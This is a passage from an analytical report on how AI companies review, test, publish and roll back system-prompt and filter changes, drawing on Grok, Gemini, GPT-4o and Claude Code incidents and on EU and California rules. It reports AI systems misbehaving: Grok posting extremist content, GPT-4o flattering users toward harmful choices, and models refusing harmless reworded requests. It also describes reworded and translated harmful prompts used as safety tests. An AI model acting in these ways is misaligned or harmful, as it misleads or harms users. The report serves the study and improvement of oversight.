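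## Review, testing and publication of prompt changes

Tracing a failure to a prompt is much easier when the company records who changed which line, when they changed it, and what tests they ran first. Software companies have long kept such records for their code. After their failures in 2025 and 2026, xAI and Anthropic promised tighter control over prompts too.

### What a reviewer has to read

Most of a typical system prompt has little to do with safety. Patsakis and colleagues surveyed 407 prompts from 62 vendors and sorted each passage by its main purpose. About 58% of the classified words were in passages about tools and procedures, 12% in passages about formatting, and only 5% in passages about safety policy. Even lines with emphatic words such as NEVER or IMPORTANT concerned tools 11 times as often as harmful content.

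A company that tested only edits to its safety rules would leave most prompt edits untested. xAI blamed Grok's extremist posts on lines about tone and style, which could have gone untested under such a policy.

Many prompts also seem to contain conflicting instructions. The survey found 286 with instructions to be both brief and thorough, 116 with instructions to avoid lists but also to use lists, tables or similar formatting, and 85 with instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them. These instructions don't always contradict each other, since a company may want short answers to easy questions and long answers to hard ones.

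Patsakis and colleagues recommend keeping numbered versions of prompts, testing each new version against the old one, and using software to look for contradictions and outdated references. Such software needs careful tuning. A checker that flagged every request for both brevity and thoroughness would flag 70% of the prompts in the survey, and reviewers would soon ignore it. PromptLint, an existing checker, flagged possible passwords or other secrets in four prompts that contained none.

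Outdated references are a problem because prompts contain many names, dates and web addresses. One leaked prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent has 34,900 words and mentions 15 distinct model names or versions a total of 753 times. Willison's *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”* quotes a newer example from the Claude Opus 5 prompt, a notice that Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored them on July 1. The model could not have learned this in training. Someone at Anthropic has to remember to update or delete the notice.

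The survey's percentages are rough. Only 31 of the 407 prompts came from an official source, and the rest were unverified leaks or reconstructions. In a check of 48 passages, the software that sorted them was right 73% of the time, as judged by a keyword-based score rather than a human reader. It was right on four of six passages about tools and four of six about safety. Such errors probably wouldn't reverse the gap between 58% and 5%.

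### xAI's promises and the July failure

On May 15, 2025, after Grok's replies about "white genocide", xAI made three promises in a statement quoted by IT-Online. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, because someone had bypassed the existing process. It would also have a team monitor Grok around the clock to respond faster when automated systems missed a bad reply. Less than eight weeks later, the old instructions returned to Grok's prompt.

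Publishing the prompts gave no warning in July because the public files did not contain the offending lines. The promised review may not have applied either, since xAI blamed an update to upstream code, and a rule about editing the prompt doesn't necessarily cover code that decides which instructions reach the model. xAI hasn't said whether anyone reviewed the update, so its staff may have followed the new rule and still caused the failure.

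The monitoring is harder to excuse. By xAI's account, the instructions went live at about 11 PM and the company noticed bad replies the next morning. A team working overnight should have noticed sooner, unless the bad replies had only just begun.

xAI then removed the old code and restructured the whole system, according to Engadget, and promised to publish the new prompt. When it edited Grok 4's prompt a few days later to stop the searches for Musk's opinions and the "MechaHitler" meme, it shared the details on GitHub, as Fortune (2025) reports. So xAI did keep its promise to publish changes in that case.

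Later accounts of xAI's practice seem to conflict. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, including those for Grok 4 and the bot on X. But in April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. He may not have counted xAI as a major lab, or may have thought its published prompts were no longer reliable.

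### Why a published prompt may not be the one in use

The simplest reason a published prompt may differ from the deployed one is that someone forgot to copy a change to the public files. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (July 2025), Willison urged xAI to update its public files automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

Even with automatic copying, the public file may not be the exact text the model receives. xAI labels its collection of prompts as Jinja, a language for writing templates. A template can contain blanks that software fills in, such as the date, and passages that the software includes only under certain conditions. A reader can see all the conditional passages but can't tell which ones the model received in a particular conversation.

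Other software can also add text that isn't in the template, as happened with Grok in July. OpenAI adds such text on purpose, and it seems to include more than the date. A user extracted what appears to be GPT-5's hidden API prompt, which sets the default wordiness at 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison thought the text was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it.

A company may also publish only part of a prompt. Anthropic has published prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024 and promised to log changes to them, but the Future of Life Institute notes that these prompts don't apply to the API. It also cites Willison's finding that they leave out the descriptions of the model's tools.

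The missing part seems to be large. Patsakis and colleagues compared five published Claude prompts with leaked versions for the same models:

| Average of five prompts | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Share about tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |

Multiplying these averages gives about 1,100 words on safety in the published prompts and 1,800 in the leaked ones. For tools, the figures are roughly 500 and 11,600. The published prompts include much of the safety text but very little of the text about tools, so they make safety look like a larger share of the full prompts than it is.

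Four of the five leaked files contained between 76% and 94% of the official text, measured in five-word runs, which suggests that those leaks are largely genuine. The fifth, for Sonnet 4.6, contained only 38%. The overlap can't verify the extra 17,000 words, because Anthropic hasn't published them.

Claude Code is closed source, and in October 2025 Willison had to intercept its system prompt to read it. The prompts Anthropic publishes for its website and apps would therefore not have revealed any of the tool's faults in spring 2026.

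Partial publication is still useful because it let the New York Times replay Grok's old prompts, which nobody could do for most other companies. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. But to rule out a repeat of Grok's July 2025 failure, a company would need to log the final text that reaches the model after all its other software has run.

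### Anthropic's promises for Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model. It would keep removing individual lines to measure their effects, and would limit model-specific instructions to the model they were written for. It would also gradually release any change that might make the tool less capable, with a soak period to watch the change before relying on it.

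These controls are best suited to problems like the limit on message length. A broader set of evaluations eventually detected the harm from that limit, and applying the instruction only to Opus 4.7 would have avoided affecting the two older models.

Rules about prompt changes fit the caching bug less well because they don't cover code. Anthropic also promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. That should help with similar bugs, although it would not necessarily have exposed this one.

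More testing would not have stopped Anthropic from lowering the default reasoning effort, because the company had already measured the loss and accepted it. A gradual release might have helped by letting Anthropic hear complaints before it changed the default for everyone.

A gradual release is also the best way to compare two prompts on real requests. If the company assigns users to the old and new prompts at random, both groups send roughly the same mix of requests to the same model, so any clear difference in failure rates comes from the prompt. But rare failures take many replies to detect. If one reply in 10,000 fails, the company needs about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance that at least one fails, and someone still has to recognise the failure.

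Anthropic did not promise to publish the results of these tests or a list of the changes it makes, so outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps its promises. A few months without a serious prompt failure would be only weak evidence that it had, since such failures are uncommon. Anthropic's similar promise after its server faults of 2025 did not prevent the faults of spring 2026.

### What a test with one wording misses

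Safety tests usually word each harmful request in only one way. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured how much this can hide. They took 370 harmful requests from standard tests and made four other versions of each:

- a paraphrase, made by translating the request into another language and back
- a Chinese translation
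- an English version with some phrases in Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question

Five models answered every version under the same system prompt, at temperature zero to minimise chance variation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether each answer gave useful help with the harmful request. Its judgements closely matched those of a human who labelled 185 of the answers.

Let uᵢⱼ be 1 if a model gives harmful help with request i in wording j, and 0 otherwise. With n requests, and with the original as wording 1, the usual test and the broader one measure:

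r_original = (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ₁

r_any = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ uᵢⱼ

The broader measure counts a request as a failure if any of its five wordings gets harmful help:

| Model | Original wording | Worst single wording | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
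| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

Counting all five wordings raised the rate to between 1.3 and 2.3 times the rate for the original alone. (The paper gives the upper figure as 2.2, but its results for GPT-4o come to 2.3.)

The broader measure can never be lower than the usual one, because it includes the original wording, so this result doesn't mean that an ordinary user gets harmful help twice as often as the usual test suggests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, each of the other four wordings produced harmful help less often on average than the original. But different requests failed under different wordings, and 48 requests that looked safe in the original wording failed in at least one other.

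The results are unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, no request that had looked safe became unsafe. The choice of wordings is a bigger limitation, since three of the four new versions relied on the same translation software. The models are also outdated, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

Zhou and colleagues varied the user's request, not the system prompt, so they did not measure the effect of editing a system prompt. But their results suggest how a before-and-after test could mislead a company. Suppose a new line in the prompt stops ten failures in the exact wordings the company tests but causes twenty in other wordings of the same requests. The company would see an improvement in its test and release a less safe prompt.

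Testing each request in a few wordings finds more failures than testing it in one. On average, one wording found 53% of the requests that failed under any of the five, and three found 85%, although these figures apply only to this set of wordings. A company should also reword harmless requests. In a separate test of 250 harmless requests, between 6% and 18% were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other.

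Testing 400 requests in three wordings on four models, under both the old prompt and the new one, requires 9,600 replies, even if each test runs only once. A company can automate these tests, but it still has to think of the right conditions to test. For example, Claude Code's caching bug appeared only after an hour's break, and Grok's worst replies may have depended on hostile threads.

### Whether the law requires a new assessment

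The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code or by showing in another way that they meet the rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. It applies to models, not to the AI systems built on them, but it recognises that risk assessments should consider the surrounding software as far as providers can reasonably foresee it, because that software can affect how well safeguards work.

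The code requires a company to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again whenever the conditions in Measure 7.6 for updating its report on the model are met. The company must also run lighter tests at points it chooses, based on factors such as user access or the computing power used to answer. Poor results can lead to a fuller assessment. The rules on timing don't mention prompt edits or filter changes, so they would not automatically require a full assessment for a new prompt.

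A change to a filter is more likely to have legal consequences. The code directs companies to reassess their safety frameworks if they have reason to think the frameworks are no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become materially less effective. Switching off the filter on Fable 5.1 would very probably qualify, but adding a line about Grok's tone to its system prompt probably would not.

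Companies that follow the code must also give regulators the system prompt. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, takes this to mean the prompts for all of a company's own systems that use the model. It suggests comparing those prompts with ones that outsiders have extracted, to check that they are really in use. This check is sensible after Grok's July failure, but regulators don't have to adopt it. Submitted prompts can also go out of date quickly. Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed from one release to the next in Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models.

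California leaves more of the decision to companies. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

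The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published framework how it decides whether a change qualifies. Neither the law's definitions nor its disclosure rules mention system prompts or filters. The law counts the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" when measuring a model's size, which suggests that legislators mainly had changes to the weights in mind.

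The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Grok's offensive posts, Gemini's pictures and Claude Code's faults would have been outside that definition anyway.

The definition of a substantial modification matters more for a model like Fable 5.1, whose filters keep the public from using its dangerous skills. A developer could write a framework that counts only new weights as a substantial modification, then remove a filter without publishing a new report. The developer would still have to follow its framework and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If its last report relied on the filter to show that the risk was under control, continuing to make that claim after removing the filter could break the law.

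## Whether configuration failures are easier to correct

A company can be quick at one part of correcting a failure and slow at another. It has to notice the failure, stop it (if only by switching the feature off), give users a version that works, and change whatever let the fault through.

The table lists these times separately for the main cases. The time to stop runs from when the company noticed the failure, and the time to repair runs from when the company stopped it. Prevention has no end date, so the last column lists only later failures of a similar kind. The table includes GPT-4o for comparison because OpenAI had changed its weights.

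| Episode | To notice | To stop | To repair the function | Similar failure later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Unknown | Unknown (a few hours including noticing) | Apparently at once | After 54 days |
| Grok, July 2025 | 1 to 13 hours | 3 to 15 hours | About 4 days at most | Within about a week |
| Gemini, February 2024 | Up to 3 weeks | About 1 day after the pictures spread | At least 188 days | Unknown |
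| GPT-4o, April 2025 | About 3 days | Hours, and only partly | 1 to 2 days | Unknown |
| Claude Code, lower effort | Unknown | Unknown (34 days including noticing) | At once | Unknown |
| Claude Code, caching bug | Unknown | Unknown (15 days including noticing) | At once | Unknown |
| Claude Code, length limit | Up to 4 days | Almost at once | At once | Unknown |

In most of these cases, the repair took little time once the company had decided to make it. The exception was Gemini, whose repair took over six months.

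The fault that training introduced in GPT-4o lasted about five days, less time than Claude Code's lowered effort setting or its caching bug. A change to the weights therefore isn't always slower to undo than a configuration change, if the company has kept the old weights.

The table also includes only failures that people noticed. A prompt edit that made a chatbot slightly worse at recognising a user in distress could last for months without anyone complaining. The typical delay may therefore be longer than in these cases.

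Google and xAI also differed in whether repair or prevention came first. After the Gemini failure, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", according to Michigan Public (2024). Google brought back pictures of people only after improving its tests. xAI restored Grok's prompt in May 2025 and then promised stricter review. Users had a working Grok much sooner, but it failed again in July. Two companies are too few to show that the order made the difference.

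### Expected hours of failure in a year

Engineers who run large online services estimate their unreliability from how often they fail and how long each failure lasts. Google Cloud's *Know thy enemy* uses these two quantities to calculate an expected yearly loss, and Sachto (2022), in *Are your SLOs realistic?*, divides the duration into time to detect and time to repair. The same approach works for changes to an AI product:

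H = N × p × (T_notice + T_repair)

H is the expected hours of failure per year, N is the number of changes, and p is the share of changes that are faulty. T_repair here ends when the failure stops, even if full function hasn't returned.

| Type of change | Changes a year | Share faulty | Hours per fault | Hours of failure a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edits, fault found quickly | 52 | 2% | 16 | 17 |
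| Weight updates | 5 | 20% | 120 | 120 |
| Prompt edits, fault found slowly | 52 | 2% | 816 | 849 |

The shares of faulty changes are invented, and the figure of 52 is based on one prompt edit a week. The other values have some factual basis. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. Grok's old instructions were live for about 16 hours in July 2025. About 120 hours passed between the start of GPT-4o's faulty update and the end of the rollback. Claude Code's lower effort setting was the default for 34 days, or 816 hours.

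With these values, each type of change produces about one fault a year, so the difference comes almost entirely from how long the fault lasts. Prompt edits lose their advantage once a fault lasts longer than about 115 hours (just under five days). The caching bug lasted three times that long.

Faster repair hardly helps when a fault goes unnoticed for weeks. If restoring the prompt took one of the 816 hours, restoring it instantly would save about one hour a year, while halving the time to notice the fault would save more than 400. Frequent editing can also cancel the advantage. A company that edited its prompt every day, with the same share of faulty edits and the same 16 hours per fault, would expect about 117 hours of failure a year, almost as many as from the weight updates.

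The formula leaves out the number of people a fault affects, which Sachto's method includes. She recommends releasing changes gradually. If only 5% of users had received the 34-day fault, the yearly figure would equal about 42 hours for everyone. But a smaller group produces fewer complaints, so the company might take longer to notice the fault.

Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* uses simulations to show that mean recovery times are a poor basis for decisions or for judging trends. For example, nine faults of four hours each and one of 34 days have a mean of about 85 hours, which is far from the length of any of them. A company could therefore have a good year followed by a terrible one without any change in its procedures.

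The formula is useful for comparing delays, but it can't rank the episodes by harm, because an hour of Grok praising Hitler in public does more harm than an hour of Claude Code writing slightly worse code.

### Why companies are slow to notice bad replies

Ordinary monitoring software checks for failed requests, slow responses and overloaded machines. It may miss a chatbot's offensive reply because the reply can arrive on time without causing an error.

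Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Automatic monitors detected the rest. Generative AI incidents also took about 72% longer to bring under control on average, and took longer for every type of fix the researchers compared. (Microsoft did not disclose the times in hours.)

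In 14.5% of the serious incidents, a service ran normally but returned bad output or applied its content filter wrongly. Chen and colleagues note that users often report such problems. Configuration faults caused 24.5% of the serious incidents, and engineers resolved only 15.2% of them with some kind of rollback to an earlier version.

These figures are of little use for estimating how long a typical prompt fault lasts, because the study counts server settings, such as the number of copies of a model, as "configuration", and nearly half the generative AI services were still in development or preview. The figures are better evidence that companies had weaker alarms for these services than for their older ones.

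User complaints can make up for weak alarms, but they are hard to interpret. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, recalls in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that people sometimes reported a decline when she knew that neither the model nor its prompt had changed. She suspected that they had been unlucky with a few requests. Treating every such report as a fault would waste a lot of time, but a company that dismissed them could miss a real one.

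Companies also sometimes have evidence of a problem and decide not to act on it. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Anthropic's users complained soon after it lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort, but the company first tried to make the setting easier to find. Better alerts would have helped little in either case, because the delay came partly from how the companies weighed the evidence they already had.

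### The argument from reversibility

Askell describes the system prompt as "cheap to iterate on" and calls it "the less robust but faster way of just solving problems". An earlier Claude model had a habit of starting replies with "Certainly", so Anthropic added a line to the prompt telling it not to, as a quick fix while it prepared a slower, more lasting one through training. Anthropic deleted the line after training had reduced the habit.

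A company can restore a saved prompt in minutes, without training anything or first finding the cause of the failure. Testing the prompt with different parts removed can help it find the line responsible. Sachto points out that restoring an earlier release often helps users much sooner than building a corrected one, even though the underlying fault remains.

A company can also repair a prompt more selectively than model weights, because it can delete one line and keep the rest. OpenAI's faulty update to GPT-4o included the new feedback signal as well as work on memory and more recent data. Returning to the old weights presumably removed those improvements along with the flattery.

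Restoring old prompt text is usually safer than writing a new correction, because a rollback brings back errors the company has already seen. Askell warns that pushing a model away from one error changes the kind of error it makes. For example, a model told to apologise less may err by being rude instead.

Company officials have made a version of this argument in public. Fortune reported that after users found the February 2025 instruction that protected Musk and Trump, xAI's Igor Babuschkin wrote that the company had "immediately reverted it" and that "the system is working as it should". Raghavan was more modest. He said he couldn't promise that Gemini would never produce offensive results, but he promised that Google would act whenever it identified a problem.

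Both statements concern what happens after someone has found the fault, but finding it is often the slowest part. Babuschkin's system worked because users could read the prompt, and the instruction named Musk. It would not have worked in July, when the old instructions were missing from the public files. A quick rollback also requires an acceptable earlier version, which Google lacked for Gemini.

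### The argument from fragility

Critics of Grok's failures have focused on how small a change can cause one. "A single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people," Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told Czopek. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the data scientist Patrick Hall says that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". If he is right, even a careful prompt writer can't be sure how a new line will change the model's behavior.

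Very few people may need to agree to a configuration change. According to xAI, a single employee changed Grok's prompt in February and again in May, and a single code update accidentally changed it in July.

Another case came days after xAI had promised stricter review. NZCity's *For hours, chatbot Grok wanted to talk about a 'white genocide'* (2025) reports that a programmer with no connection to the company used its public GitHub page to propose an instruction to treat claims of "white genocide" as true, and an xAI engineer accepted it. xAI reversed the change before it could take effect on X, which is partial evidence that configuration failures are easy to reverse. It is unclear whether an edit to the public files would have reached the live bot without a further step. Still, the engineer approved almost exactly the kind of instruction that the new review was supposed to stop.

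xAI's corrections also failed to last. Its February failure came to light 80 days before the one in May, and the July failure followed 54 days after that. Each time, the company removed the text that it blamed but left other ways for bad instructions to reach the model.

Small changes to training can also have large effects. Andrew Berry of the University of Technology Sydney told NZCity that "little tweaks can make a massive difference", citing GPT-4o, whose training OpenAI had changed. New weights, like new prompts, can reach every user at once. But prompts take much less work to change, and at some companies the changes go through fewer checks.

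A company can reduce this difference by testing each prompt edit and releasing it gradually, as OpenAI does when it first tries new weights on a small group. But this gives up some of the speed that makes prompts attractive. As a compromise, the company could require full testing for new text but let engineers restore the last working version immediately. That exemption should cover only versions that worked recently with the current weights. Grok's July failure happened because old instructions came back, so text isn't safe just because the company has used it before.

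A quick rollback helps only if the people who can undo a change want to. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist, told AP, in a comment that NZCity reproduces, that it is "awfully easy" for the people in charge of these systems to manipulate the version of truth the systems give. If a chatbot's owner wants its answers slanted, nobody inside the company will treat the slant as a fault and restore the old prompt.

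### Harm that a rollback leaves behind

Restoring a prompt affects only future replies. Many of Grok's "white genocide" posts were deleted in May 2025, according to Platformer, but people had already read them. Many of Grok's July posts survive as screenshots.

Software agents can also do practical harm that remains after their settings are corrected. When Anthropic restored Claude Code's settings, the poorer code that the tool had already written stayed in customers' projects. The company reset every subscriber's usage limits, which returned some of what people had paid for but not the hours they had spent. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file if they notice the bad edit, but an agent can't take back a confidential email it has sent or recover a database after deleting the only copy.

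People may also act on bad advice before the company corrects it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it had come to recognise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Monday's rollback would not have helped someone who resigned from a job on Saturday because ChatGPT praised the idea. OpenAI hasn't reported how often this kind of thing happened, so the size of the harm is unknown.

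Quick correction can still prevent a lot of permanent harm. Suppose that such harm occurs at random, at an average rate of λ per hour of failure. The chance of at least one case during H hours is then:

1 − e^(−λH)

If λ is one case per 100 hours, the chance of at least one case of permanent harm is about 16% for a failure lasting 17 hours, 70% for 120 hours, and over 99.9% for 849 hours, so the faster repair is clearly valuable. But if λ is one case per hour, which is plausible for a serious fault in a product with hundreds of millions of users, permanent harm is almost certain even in 17 hours, and the company can only limit the number of cases.

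For the most dangerous capabilities, a single reply could cause harm that correcting the configuration would not undo. If a company accidentally switched off the filter on a model that can write working exploits, an attacker could obtain an exploit before the company noticed, and would still have it after the company switched the filter back on.

The possibility of irreversible harm doesn't by itself favour training over configuration. A model with a trained fault can also delete a database, and the company may take longer to fix it. For harm that nobody can undo, the chance of releasing a faulty change matters more than the time needed to repair one, whichever layer the fault is in. The number of people who receive the change before anyone has checked how it behaves also matters.

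A product can make some harm reversible by delaying the effect of the model's output, which leaves time to cancel if the model is wrong. It could hold a public reply until a filter has checked it, or ask the user before an agent deletes files or sends money. These checks slow the product down, and people who approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading the requests. The checks are also usually part of the deployment configuration, so a later edit could remove them.
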